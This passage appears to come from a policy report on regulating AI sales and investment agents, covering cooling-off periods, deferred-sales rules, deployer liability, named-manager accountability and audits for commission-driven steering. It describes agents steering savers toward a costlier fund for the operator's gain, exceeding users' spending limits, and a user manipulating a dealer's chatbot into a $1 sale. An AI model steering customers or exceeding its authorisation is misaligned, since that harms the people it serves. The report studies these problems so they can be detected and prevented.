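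Businesses with something to hide may have declined to answer, so the true rates could be higher. Satisfied customers also have no reason to cancel. A 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the FTC found nobody who had used the Cooling-Off Rule, but 78% of the buyers were very satisfied. About 82% received their goods after the three-day cancellation period ended, so they had to decide whether to cancel before trying the product.

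Sovern draws on behavioural research to explain why dissatisfied buyers might keep a purchase. People become attached to things quickly. In one experiment, researchers gave some participants a mug and others a candy bar, and about nine in ten in each group refused to swap. Buyers also tend to leave things as they are and to discount evidence that they chose badly. Some buy because they expect to cancel later, then never find the time. Consumer Action's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* similarly reports that Australians who had signed expensive contracts at home for poor educational software were very unlikely to cancel within the ten days allowed.

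The right can therefore help the seller. In Sovern's survey, 31% of the businesses that answered the question thought customers were more willing to buy because they could cancel. An AI agent could encourage sales by telling every customer "you can always change your mind," even though few customers cancel.

Telling buyers aloud about their right to cancel seems to help a little. Of the businesses that gave only written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those that also mentioned the right aloud. One business avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". The businesses that mentioned it may have differed in other ways, and their cancellation rates were still low. An AI agent can easily give spoken notice in every sale, but a reminder a few days later would reach the buyer after the conversation had ended.

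A right to cancel may benefit customers even if few of them use it. Sovern told Marketplace (*Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*, 2024) that businesses may respond to the right by offering better deals, which give customers less reason to cancel. Whether businesses do this depends largely on how much a cancelled sale costs them.

### What pressure is worth to the seller

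Suppose an honest AI agent sells a product to 20 of every 100 customers, and a high-pressure version sells it to 40. If returns cost the seller nothing and the 20 customers who would have bought anyway all keep the product, the high-pressure version earns more unless all 20 of the others cancel. Even then, the seller is no worse off than if its agent had been honest.

Returns usually cost something, which lowers the threshold:

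break-even cancellation rate = (1 − 20 ÷ 40) × profit per sale ÷ (profit per sale + cost per return)

If the seller earns $100 on each sale and loses $50 on each return, the threshold is 33%. It falls to 25% if a return costs $100. For insurance or a subscription, where there are no goods to send back, it stays close to 50%.

Few of the businesses in Sovern's survey came near these rates. If 2% of buyers cancel and each return costs the seller $50, the high-pressure agent earns $3,880 per 100 customers and the honest one earns $2,000. Even if 5% cancelled, each return would have to cost $900 to bring the high-pressure agent's earnings down to the honest agent's. A cancellation right can help the buyers who use it, but when so few cancel, it gives the seller almost no reason to change the agent's instructions.

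### What happened when regulators imposed a pause

Britain tested a waiting period for guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which car dealers sell alongside cars. If the car is stolen or written off, the policy covers the gap between the motor insurer's payout and what the owner originally paid or still owes. Between 2008 and 2012, customers received only £10 in claims for every £100 they spent on dealers' policies. Since September 2015, dealers have had to give customers standard information, including that they can buy the insurance elsewhere, and then wait two clear days before completing the sale. A customer who wants the policy sooner can contact the dealer the next day to buy it.

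*An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018), produced for the FCA, estimated that the intervention reduced dealers' GAP sales by 16% to 23%. The share of dealers' GAP customers who shopped around rose from 17% to 45%, though the two surveys used different methods. Separate sellers' share of the market rose only from 6% to 8%, so many people apparently decided they did not want the insurance. The estimated benefit to consumers was £26 million to £28 million a year, against continuing costs of about £1 million.

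The pause could do little for the 49% of dealers' GAP customers who had made up their minds before they bought the car. 63% thought they had completed the insurance purchase on the day the dealer introduced it. Some may have misremembered, or some dealers may have ignored the rule. Because the information and the pause began together, the study cannot show how much each contributed.

In October 2021, Australia imposed a stricter pause on most insurance sold as an add-on to another purchase. ASIC's *The deferred sales model for add-on insurance* (2021) explains that the seller must wait four days before selling the insurance, counted from when the customer has both committed to the main purchase and received a standard information sheet. The customer cannot waive the wait. The seller also cannot take card details on the first day and charge the card on the fifth, because the customer must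 take a further step to buy.

Sales appear to have collapsed. Damian Chadwick, who runs an insurance company, told GoAutoNews Premium in 2022 that he understood some providers' sales had fallen by more than 90%. In the Actuaries Institute's *From “Deep Fried Bananas” to “Wholesome Banana Bread”?*, Tim Spicer, general manager of another insurer, described a "near-complete demise" of add-on car insurance. Both men have a commercial interest in the subject, and no controlled study supports the 90% figure. A fall in sales is still plausible, since the Australian wait is longer than the British one and has no option to buy the next day.

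Lower sales are a benefit only if the insurance was poor value. Spicer argues that dealers replaced it with weaker products that were often backed by little money. Australia exempts insurance that people would be worse off without, such as comprehensive car and home cover. Those exemptions were due to expire on 5 October 2026, and in July the Australian Treasury (2026) proposed extending them to 2031. An AI rule would need similar exemptions. It would also need to define the products it covers broadly, because a deployer can switch its agent to a substitute far faster than a car dealer can retrain staff.

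Since February 2023, Britain has also required firms offering some high-risk investments, such as peer-to-peer loans, to make first-time customers wait at least 24 hours before acting on an offer. The FCA extended this rule to cryptoassets in October 2023. The rule does not cover ordinary funds such as fund A, even though fund A's charges could cost the saver more than many small crypto purchases would.

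### Whether the pressure fades

Delay and cancellation rights both assume that persuasion wears off once the seller has gone. Senator Frank Moss argued at the FTC's 1971 hearings that high pressure would serve no purpose if a purchase had to make just as much sense after reflection. But an AI agent can stay on the buyer's phone, answer their doubts late at night and congratulate them on the choice each morning until the cooling-off period ends.

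Australia's pause partly prevents this. The seller cannot phone or meet the customer to offer the insurance during the four days, and must stop all offers if the customer asks it to. If the customer makes contact, the seller can respond but must keep to the subject the customer raised. For example, a customer who asks how long a policy's waiting period is should get an answer without a sales pitch.

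Written offers remain legal, however, and a typed chat arguably counts as writing. Australia's separate ban on unsolicited selling of financial products handles this better. Allens' *ASIC guidance on hawking reforms* (2021) says the ban covers any conversation in which people expect an immediate response, including instant messages and chatbots. A pause designed for AI agents should use that definition.

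A pause without contact from the seller may not be enough to make customers reconsider if the agent persuaded them with plausible reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and that the effect had not faded two months later. In experiments on political persuasion published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month. Neither study involved buying anything, but both suggest that the effect of an argument can last well beyond a two-day pause. In the bookshop experiments, few people changed their decision even after learning which books were sponsored.

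Another problem is that nothing about fund A will look wrong to the saver after 14 days. A pause helps with this kind of purchase only if the buyer gets new information. The operator could send the saver the cost comparison with fund B at the start of the pause, with a link to an independent comparison service and no message from the agent. The British pause similarly came with a notice that car buyers could buy the insurance elsewhere.

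### When the agent buys for its user

Cooling-off laws rest on the assumption that the person who felt the sales pressure will also reconsider the purchase. If an agent shops for its user, a merchant may aim its persuasion at the agent, and the user may not see the product until it arrives. An agent that rereads the same product page two days later will probably make the same choice unless it gets new information or someone else checks its work.

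The Mills Review, as summarised in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), describes five levels of AI autonomy. At the lower levels, a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it or takes its recommendations. At the "approver" level, the AI prepares an action and the person authorises it. At the "observer" level, the AI acts within agreed limits while the person monitors the results. The review warns that firms may find it harder to demonstrate informed consent as people delegate more decisions.

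At the approver level, the user can still reflect before each order if the confirmation screen shows the product, the price and any payment to the agent's operator. At the observer level, the user's only real decision may have been to set the agent's limits months earlier. A right to cancel matters more here, but it can expire before the user knows about the purchase. If an agent signs its user up for a European gym on 1 March and the user notices the charge on 31 March, the 14-day cancellation period may already be over. The gym must tell the consumer about the right to cancel, but it is unclear whether an email that only the agent read would count.

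The cancellation period should therefore start when the user receives a plain notice of what the agent bought, or when the goods arrive if that is later. The agent's operator should send the notice, since it knows about the purchase immediately and can reach the user directly. If the operator sends the notice late, it could pay for the return, because a merchant would reasonably object to bearing an open-ended risk caused by somebody else's software.

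American law has a narrower remedy for mistakes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a person who makes an error while dealing with a company's automated system can undo the transaction if the system gave no chance to correct the error. The person must act promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. This could help someone who accidentally orders ten laptops from a merchant's sales agent, but it does not clearly cover a person whose own agent makes the error.

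Asking for consent to every small purchase would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and users would soon approve requests without reading them. One consent can reasonably cover many small purchases if it sets real limits, such as "household supplies, up to $30 an item and $150 a month, until 31 January". The monthly limit matters because an agent that spends $20 a week will spend $1,040 a year without ever making a purchase above the $25 threshold in the American rule. The expiry date protects people who forget what they have authorised. Under Australia's ban on unsolicited selling, a customer's consent to contact similarly lasts only six weeks, and the customer can withdraw it at any time (ASIC, 2021).

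Under EU law, when a customer signs an initial agreement and a series of similar financial transactions follows, the duties to inform and explain generally apply only to the initial agreement. If there is no such agreement, they apply to the first transaction, and again after a gap of more than a year, according to the text published by EU Monitor. This rule suits an agent that invests $200 in the same index fund every month, but not one that could use the saver's permission for monthly purchases to move the whole $40,000 into fund A. A change of product or a much larger sum should require new consent.

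### Choosing between the designs

A regulator could combine several of these measures, but they suit different purchases.

| Design | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No sales contact during the pause or cooling-off period | Stops the agent from renewing the pressure | Does not change the mind of someone the agent has already convinced |
| A pause above a spending threshold | Means that a customer who does nothing does not buy | Delays good purchases, and sellers may split orders to stay below the threshold |
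| A cancellation button and a later reminder | Makes it easy for a buyer with regrets to leave | Few people may use it |
| Cancellation by the user's own agent | Overcomes the buyer's inertia | Could produce mass returns |

A contact ban should still allow delivery updates, safety warnings and answers to the customer's questions. In Australia, a seller who makes an offer during the pause must show that it related to the customer's reason for getting in touch, which an AI seller could do from its chat records. In 2019 the Australian government considered a tighter limit of one written approach after the pause and none after that, according to McCabe Curwood's *Deferring Add-on Insurance*. That limit would be a good fit for AI agents because they can repeat an offer so easily.

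Cancellation by the user's agent would change the economics of selling the most. On day 13, an agent could check whether the user had opened the box, whether the product matched the original request and whether a better one cost less. If agents cancelled half of all high-pressure sales, high-pressure selling would become unprofitable. But agents could also use cancellation rights to order three laptops, let the user choose one and return the other two.

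Honest sellers would bear much of that cost. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 laptops, earns $100 on each one that customers keep and loses $50 on each return. With 5% returns it makes $92,500. With 30% it makes $55,000, and it would have to charge about $54 more per laptop kept to make up the difference. Careful buyers would then be paying for returns made by other people's agents. EU rules limit this problem by letting sellers deduct for wear and charge buyers for return postage, but a wealthy user might accept $15 in postage for the convenience.

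A short hold before dispatch would avoid most of these costs. For a purchase above, say, $500, the shop could wait 24 hours while the user or their agent checked the order, and either could cancel it free of charge. After dispatch, the user's agent would need the user's confirmation to return the goods, unless the purchase had exceeded the user's limits. Someone who needed a laptop the same day could avoid the hold by buying it without the sales agent.

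For the $40,000, a pause is better than a right to cancel, because a right to cancel would let the saver back out at the fund manager's expense if the market fell. At 5% a year, waiting two days would cost the saver about $11 in expected growth, while switching to fund B could save about $6,500.

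## Deciding who answers for what the agent says and does

If the saver buys fund A despite the pause and learns at 67 that it cost them $6,500, they will want someone to repay it. A customer of a human broker can claim against the brokerage, and a regulator can bar the broker from the industry. When an AI agent gave the advice, courts and regulators have to identify a company or person responsible for it.

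### How the law holds human sellers responsible

American stockbrokers must pass an introductory exam and usually the Series 7 exam, then continue training every year. British investment advisers need a recognised qualification and at least 35 hours of training a year. These rules require sellers to show that they know their subject before they meet customers.

FINRA also requires each brokerage to assign every broker to a supervisor, review messages to customers and test its procedures every year. If a broker breaks securities law, the SEC can penalise the firm or the supervisor for failing to supervise reasonably.

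Supervision depends on records. American brokerages must keep business messages for at least three years, and investment advisers must keep them for five. In the EU and the UK, investment firms must record calls and messages intended to lead to trades, and keep the records for five years. Between December 2021 and late 2024, the SEC charged more than 100 firms with record-keeping failures and imposed over $2 billion in penalties. Most of the cases arose because staff had discussed business on private phones.

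Regulators can also ban individuals from the industry. In a 2019 study of American financial advisers, Egan, Matvos and Seru found that about half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another job in the industry within a year, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again.

Employers must generally also pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a British firm of solicitors had to compensate a client whom its clerk had defrauded, although only the clerk had profited.

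### Replacing the fear of losing a career

| Rule for human sellers | Does it rely on fear for a livelihood? | Possible replacement for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exam and licence | Partly, because a regulator can withdraw the licence | Tests of the whole product before release |
| Continuing training | Mostly not | New tests after each change to the model, its instructions or its product data |
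| Supervision | Partly, because supervisors risk their own careers | A named manager who answers for the product |
| Record-keeping | No | The same duty, extended to the model version and its instructions |
| Personal ban | Entirely | Suspension of the product or of one feature |
| Employer's liability | No | The same liability for the deployer |

A written exam is a poor approval test for software. Language models had passed bar and medical licensing exams by 2023, and a model that knows the rules can still give bad advice, as GPT-5 nano did with the 24-month office contract. An approval test should therefore use realistic conversations. If an agent makes an unsuitable recommendation in one conversation out of 1,000, a test of 3,000 conversations has a 95% chance of producing at least one unsuitable recommendation. At 50 cents each, the conversations would cost $1,500, plus the cost of judging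 the answers.

Passing once is not enough, because small software changes can do great damage. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after technicians failed to copy new code to one of its eight servers. In 2023 the robo-adviser Betterment paid a $9 million SEC penalty over its automated tax service. The SEC found that coding errors and an undisclosed change to the software affected more than 25,000 accounts and cost clients about $4 million in tax benefits.

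EU rules on algorithmic trading offer a template. Since 2018, trading firms have had to test their algorithms before release and before any substantial update, have a designated person authorise each release, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. If a deployer rents its language model, the developer may change the model without asking, so the contract should let the deployer keep the old version until the new one passes its tests.

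Regulators can also license the people who build the software. Since January 2017 FINRA has required the people mainly responsible for designing certain trading algorithms to pass an exam and register. An equivalent rule could cover whoever approves a financial agent's instructions or training rewards, which would put that person's career at risk if the agent broke the rules.

Suspension can put similar pressure on a company. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and an age check. A regulator that suspends an investing agent should stop only new recommendations and purchases, so that existing customers can still sell.

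### The deployer and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known case on a deployer's liability began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as a page linked in the reply explained.

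When Moffatt sued, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, the tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one page against another. Moffatt received C$812, including interest and fees.

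The decision does not bind other courts, but some legislatures have adopted the same principle. Under a 2024 Utah law, a company accused of breaking certain consumer laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

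*Moffatt* would help the saver if the assistant falsely said that fund A charged 0.5%. It would help much less if the assistant described fund A accurately but mentioned fund B only in the last line, because the tribunal's decision rested on a false statement. In that second case, the saver would probably have to rely on a suitability duty or a duty of loyalty to recover the $6,500, and an operator outside the regulatory perimeter may owe neither.

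A regulator can do more against an authorised firm. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over a robo-adviser that worked as Schwab intended. It charged no advisory fee but held part of each customer's money in cash, which a Schwab bank lent out at a profit. The SEC found that Schwab's own analysis had shown the cash would reduce customers' returns under most market conditions, and that Schwab had not told them.

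More recent American legal actions have often concerned what companies say about their AI. The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025 over promises to small businesses that bought its conversational sales agents, including claims about earnings and refunds. The case was not based on anything the agents told shoppers. No court appears to have decided who must compensate a customer if a language model steers them into an expensive investment using only true statements.

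### Why the law does not treat software as an agent

In American law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. Agents owe duties of their own, and people can sue them. Under the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act uses the term "electronic agent", but it treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it. British law is similar. Mills cites the Law Commission's view that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them.

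Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, argued in 2023 that courts should use agency principles anyway. He thought it impractical to register every program that might give investment advice, because users decide what a general-purpose model does and anyone may soon be able to run one. Courts can instead use agency law to settle disputes after the fact, by examining what authority someone appeared to give. If a developer markets a model as able to act as an investment adviser, a reasonable user will believe it, and the developer should answer for bad advice. A developer that calls its model experimental and unfit for investment advice would have a stronger defence.

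The same test applies to an agent that buys. Suppose the saver authorises an agent to invest $5,000 and it orders $40,000 of fund A. Under agency principles, a court would ask whether the fund's seller could reasonably believe that the saver had authorised the larger order. If the seller had seen the limit, the saver should be able to cancel the order.

Solowey also suggests that the model itself could owe the user a fiduciary duty, and points out that nineteenth-century courts allowed claims against ships. But a court could seize and sell a ship to pay a claim. Solowey accepts that recovering money from a program is currently almost impossible, though he imagines that a program might someday hold its own funds. Until then, if only the software owes the duty, the saver has nobody to collect from. Solowey's test of apparent authority is more useful because it can make a company responsible.

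### When the product works as designed

Product liability seems a natural way to hold the developer responsible, since a manufacturer can be liable to an injured person with whom it has no contract. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed in a lawsuit brought after a teenager's death.

The saver's case is different because the recommendation of fund A may not result from a defect. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an article from the American law firm ZwillGen, explains that a product can be safe, do exactly what its maker intended and still sacrifice the user's interests for profit. Product liability concerns whether a product is dangerous or faulty, while a duty of loyalty concerns whose interests it serves.

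American courts also generally do not award damages for purely financial losses in product claims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates only for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so it does not cover a smaller pension. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

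ZwillGen suggests either widening the definition of "defect" to include foreseeably disloyal design or placing fiduciary duties on companies that sell AI as a substitute for professionals. American pension law already does something like the second. Anyone who controls a workplace pension plan's assets, or advises on them for a fee, can owe duties to its members without having a contract with them. Fiduciary duties are the better approach for the saver because they would cover a developer that trained the model to favour profitable funds, even if the software had no fault.

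### Responsibility in the $40,000 case

The saver's claim depends on who caused the recommendation and what duties that company owed.

| What went wrong | Who probably answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented a lower charge for fund A | The deployer, as in *Moffatt* | Showing that the saver relied on the figure |
| The deployer told the model to favour fund A, but every statement was true | The deployer, if it owed a duty of suitability or loyalty | Without such a duty, the saver may have no claim |
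| The developer trained the model to favour funds that pay | An authorised deployer, which could then pursue the developer under their contract | A direct claim against the developer is uncertain |
| Fund A's manager supplied a false charge | The manager, and possibly the deployer | Showing that the deployer should have checked |
| The agent advised against fund A, and the saver insisted on buying it | Usually the saver | The agent's warning must have been clear |

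It makes sense to hold the deployer responsible first, because it chose the assistant's task, took fund A's money and has a relationship with the saver, who may not know which company trained the model. A deployer that has to pay can demand compensation from its supplier, though a small deployer may have signed a contract that limits the supplier's liability. If one company both trained the model and runs the assistant, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the saver does not have to work out which company to claim against.

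Courts may still hold suppliers directly liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California held that a company selling software that screens job applicants could be liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers using it. The court treated the company, not its software, as the agent. A developer whose model does an adviser's work for a bank might face a similar argument, though *Mobley* concerned employment law.

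A user can also mislead an agent. In December 2023 a man persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. A court would be unlikely to enforce the deal, because the buyer plainly knew it was a mistake. A deployer should answer for errors that mislead honest customers, but need not honour every promise that a user tricks its agent into making.

### Named managers and the five levels of autonomy

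Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of a financial firm, and the FCA must approve those individuals. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, each must take reasonable steps to ensure their area is under effective control and complies with the rules. Where the Consumer Duty applies, they must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

Regulators can already penalise a manager over a supplier's software. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees banks' safety, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its supplier properly.

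Mills tested the regime against the review's five levels of autonomy. The examples below apply them to a bank that advises on funds.

| Level and human role | Example | Mills's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | An adviser uses AI to summarise fund documents | Works effectively |
| 2. Collaborator | An adviser and AI prepare a recommendation together | Works effectively |
| 3. Consultant | AI recommends fund B and an adviser decides | Works effectively, but the adviser may have to challenge the AI |
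| 4. Approver | AI prepares advice and an order, and an employee authorises them | Oversight becomes harder |
| 5. Observer | AI advises and trades within set limits while staff watch the results | Meaningful human control is likely to be hard to demonstrate |

The manager remains accountable at every level of autonomy, but at higher levels it is harder to show what they could reasonably have done, because the supplier may change the model or its performance may drift. The Mills Review found that no firm wanted to abandon the regime, and recommended that the FCA clarify what "reasonable steps" means for more autonomous systems. The review also valued personal accountability because an individual manager has more to lose than a company, which may treat fines as a cost of growth.

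ZwillGen gives a reason to doubt human approval at level 4. One adviser might nominally supervise 10,000 AI-managed accounts. In a 2,000-hour working year, that adviser would have 12 minutes per customer, or about 14 seconds per conversation if each customer spoke to the agent once a week. The manager should be judged on the tests, limits and alarms they put in place, because nobody could review the individual answers.

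Firms must also decide who the manager is. Addleshaw Goddard points out that many people in a firm may be involved with an AI system. For the $40,000 assistant, the head of technology, investment advice or compliance could be responsible. The head of investment advice is probably the best choice, because that person can remove fund A, refuse its payments and stop the product. The head of technology might keep the system running well without checking whether its advice is good.

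### What British regulators now expect

The FCA has chosen to explain its existing rules instead of writing special ones for AI. On 19 October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and firms' tests in its AI Lab. A parliamentary committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. LawFuel reports in *Law & AI* (2026) that the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and resilience to disruption. In an analysis published by LawFuel, the law firm Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they comply. O'Hanlon reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) that the regulator also wants clear limits on what agents may do.

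According to Albu, the FCA's November statement keeps a regulated firm and its senior managers responsible for compliance whether they built the agent or bought it. They must understand how much autonomy it has and be able to control its risks in real time. Firms also need a way to recognise a customer's own agent, establish what the customer has allowed it to do, and help if something goes wrong. A fund seller that ignored the saver's $5,000 limit would find it hard to show that it had established what the saver allowed.

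The FCA is also working with the competition, data protection and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October the four regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how they will cooperate. Cooperation matters because one purchase can raise several legal problems. For example, if an agent used the saver's private messages to sell them fund A, the FCA might examine the advice while the data regulator examined the use of the messages.

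A letter from the DRCF (2026) to ministers followed on 16 November and set out what the regulators expect of companies launching these agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter's complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Neither document gives the saver a new right to compensation, but a company that has read them can hardly claim it thought agents were exempt.

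The Competition and Markets Authority gives similar guidance to sellers of ordinary goods. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* explains that traders should have people regularly review how their agents handle prices, refunds and complaints, and should correct unlawful results promptly. A laptop shop should therefore supervise its agent even though it needs no licence and has no FCA-approved senior manager.

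### The draft AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would come closer to licensing personal agents in the United States. It would set up a federal registry of trusted agents and require them to operate like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The FTC would write security and identity standards and certify independent bodies to vet the companies that provide agents.

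商傳媒's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026) reports that a US senator's AI agent bill would require online platforms with more than 50 million monthly customers or subscribers to let users choose at least one compliant provider. Each agent would be linked to its human operator's identity, and users could grant or withdraw its permission to act. These provisions would help trace an unauthorised order and prevent further ones.

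Removal from such a registry could partly replace a personal ban, because a provider would lose its guaranteed access to customers on large platforms. But checking security and identity does not establish whether an agent gives good advice. An agent could protect the saver's password, identify its operator and still recommend fund A. The vetting bodies would also need to test recommendations, and the rules would have to stop providers from seeking out the most lenient body.

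In July Warner announced a wider package of bills on AI in financial markets, banking and other areas, according to PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has separately promised a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, though an agent that attacks a computer system is a different problem from one that sells an expensive fund. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

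### Whether strict liability would price out small savers

Under strict liability, an operator would have to pay for certain harms even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The saver would not have to prove carelessness, which is difficult when the company holds all the technical evidence. Critics reply that operators would stop advising people with little money, or charge them too much. Solowey therefore prefers a negligence standard, which would give careful developers a defence and let useful tools reach the market.

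British experience gives the critics some support. Firms have avoided offering simplified advice because they feared claims, and Ropes & Gray report that uncertainty over who is accountable has led some firms to hold back AI tools supplied by other companies. But the second problem comes from unclear rules, so a strict but clear rule might reduce it.

Whether an operator can afford to be liable for its agent's advice depends on which losses it has to cover. If it had to cover every investment loss, a 30% fall in the market would cost it $12,000 for each saver with $40,000 invested, and it would owe every saver at once. No affordable fee could cover that. If it had to compensate savers only for unsuitable or conflicted recommendations, the cost would depend mainly on how often its agent made them.

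Suppose the operator charges the saver $20 and spends $6 on the conversation. If each bad recommendation loses $6,500, the remaining $14 could cover the losses only if fewer than about 1 in 460 savers received one. A $50 charge could cover about 1 in 150. These figures leave out profit and other costs, but even $50 is far below the $1,000 that a human adviser might charge. An agent that exceeds these error rates should probably not be recommending pensions.

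Compensation also shrinks with the amount invested. A saver with $4,000 would lose about $650 in fund A, so the operator would owe a tenth as much. The cost of investigating a claim does not shrink in proportion, and a $500 investigation would make small customers unattractive. The operator could avoid most of that cost by using its records to find everyone who received the same bad recommendation and paying them without waiting for claims.

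The harder problem is that claims could all arrive at once. If one faulty instruction cost a million savers $6,500 each, the bill would be $6.5 billion. Insurers dislike such risks, and the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Mills notes that specialised AI insurance is starting to appear, but a small operator may struggle to buy enough of it.

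Strict liability is easiest to justify when fund A pays the operator, because the operator can avoid the extra risk by refusing the payment. A negligence standard may be enough for an operator with no stake in the choice. A free assistant that recommended fund B could then stay available to people with a few hundred dollars to invest.

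## Finding and proving a violation

A duty of suitability or loyalty helps the saver only if somebody discovers a breach and can prove it. Regulators find breaches by human sellers through complaints, whistleblowers, inspections, mystery shopping and sales data. Complaints and whistleblowers are likely to be much less effective against AI agents, but the other three methods could work better.

### How breaches come to light

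Complaints come from customers who know they have lost money. British banks spent years selling payment protection insurance to borrowers who could not claim on it or had never asked for it, and eventually paid about £38 billion in compensation after customers complained. A saver in fund A may never learn that they have lost money. Customers of a bank branch can also talk to each other and find that the adviser recommended the same product to all of them, whereas each user of an assistant sees a different conversation. Most people in the bookshop experiment did not notice that the chatbot was steering them.

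Whistleblowers can report a scheme only if they know about it. A bank that wants its staff to push a product must tell hundreds of employees, any of whom can go to the authorities. The SEC encourages this by paying informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. An AI operator might need only one engineer to add a line to the agent's instructions. If the bias came from training, possibly nobody in the company would know about it.

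Inspectors read files after the sale. Ellis reports in *Larger, restricted and AR firms more consistent on suitability* that the FCA assessed 1,142 pieces of advice from 656 firms and found 93.1% of them suitable. The FCA's *Assessing Suitability Review* describes the files as a statistically robust sample. But advisers write most of what is in a file, so an inspector mainly sees the adviser's version of the meeting, whereas a chat log shows both sides of the conversation.

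Mystery shoppers pose as customers and record what the seller recommends. In 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, sent shoppers on 231 visits to six large banks. Sinclair's *FSA uncovers poor bank investment advice after mystery shop* reports that about three-quarters of the shoppers received good advice, but 11% received unsuitable advice, and in 15% of visits the adviser collected too little information. The full report, on the FCA's website, lists the main faults: recommendations that carried the wrong level of risk (15% of visits), ignored the customer's finances, for example by not suggesting that they repay their debts (13%), or did not fit how long the customer wanted to invest (6%). The banks agreed to retrain advisers.

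Regulators can repeat mystery-shopping tests to see whether advice is improving. Singapore's regulator tested 500 representatives between mid-2018 and mid-2019 and found that 88% of recommendations met the client's needs, up from 70% in 2011, International Adviser reports. A program can pose as a customer to an AI agent thousands of times a day.

Regulators also look for patterns in firms' figures. When the FCA checked whether firms had delivered the regular advice reviews clients were paying for, firms reported making no attempt in fewer than 2% of cases, according to MoneyAge's *FCA review finds ‘vast majority’ of ongoing suitability reviews delivered*. For an AI agent, the most useful figure would be each fund's weekly share of recommendations. If fund A's share rose from 10% to 40% in the week its payments began, an investigator would have good reason to look further, even before reading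 any chats. The rise would not prove steering, since the fund might have cut its charges that week.

### Designing an audit for steering

An experiment can separate the effect of the payment from these other explanations. In the $40,000 case it would have five steps:

1. **Fix the customer.** A program plays a 58-year-old with $40,000 who will retire at 67, and gives the same facts every time.
2. **Change only the commission.** Fund A pays the operator in half of the conversations and pays nothing in the other half. The model, the charges and the list of funds stay the same.
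3. **Repeat.** A language model can answer the same question differently, so a single pair of conversations proves very little.
4. **Compare the rates.** The auditor counts how often the assistant recommends fund A in each group, using a definition of "recommends" written before the test.
5. **Check the harm.** The auditor works out whether fund A is worse for this customer. Here it costs them about $6,500 by age 67.

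The auditor should mix the two groups in random order, so that a software update cannot affect only one of them. The auditor should also rotate the payment among the funds. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that when skincare products were otherwise identical, language models chose the well-known brand every time. If fund A were the famous one, an auditor who only counted recommendations could mistake the effect of its familiar name for the effect of the payment.

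Wu and colleagues dealt with this in their flight-booking test by choosing the sponsors at random. They also tried two other wordings of the sponsorship instruction and found no significant difference, so their result did not depend on one phrase. In a further test, the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, but models still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average. This measures harm particularly clearly, because nobody has to guess whether the customer might have preferred the more expensive flight.

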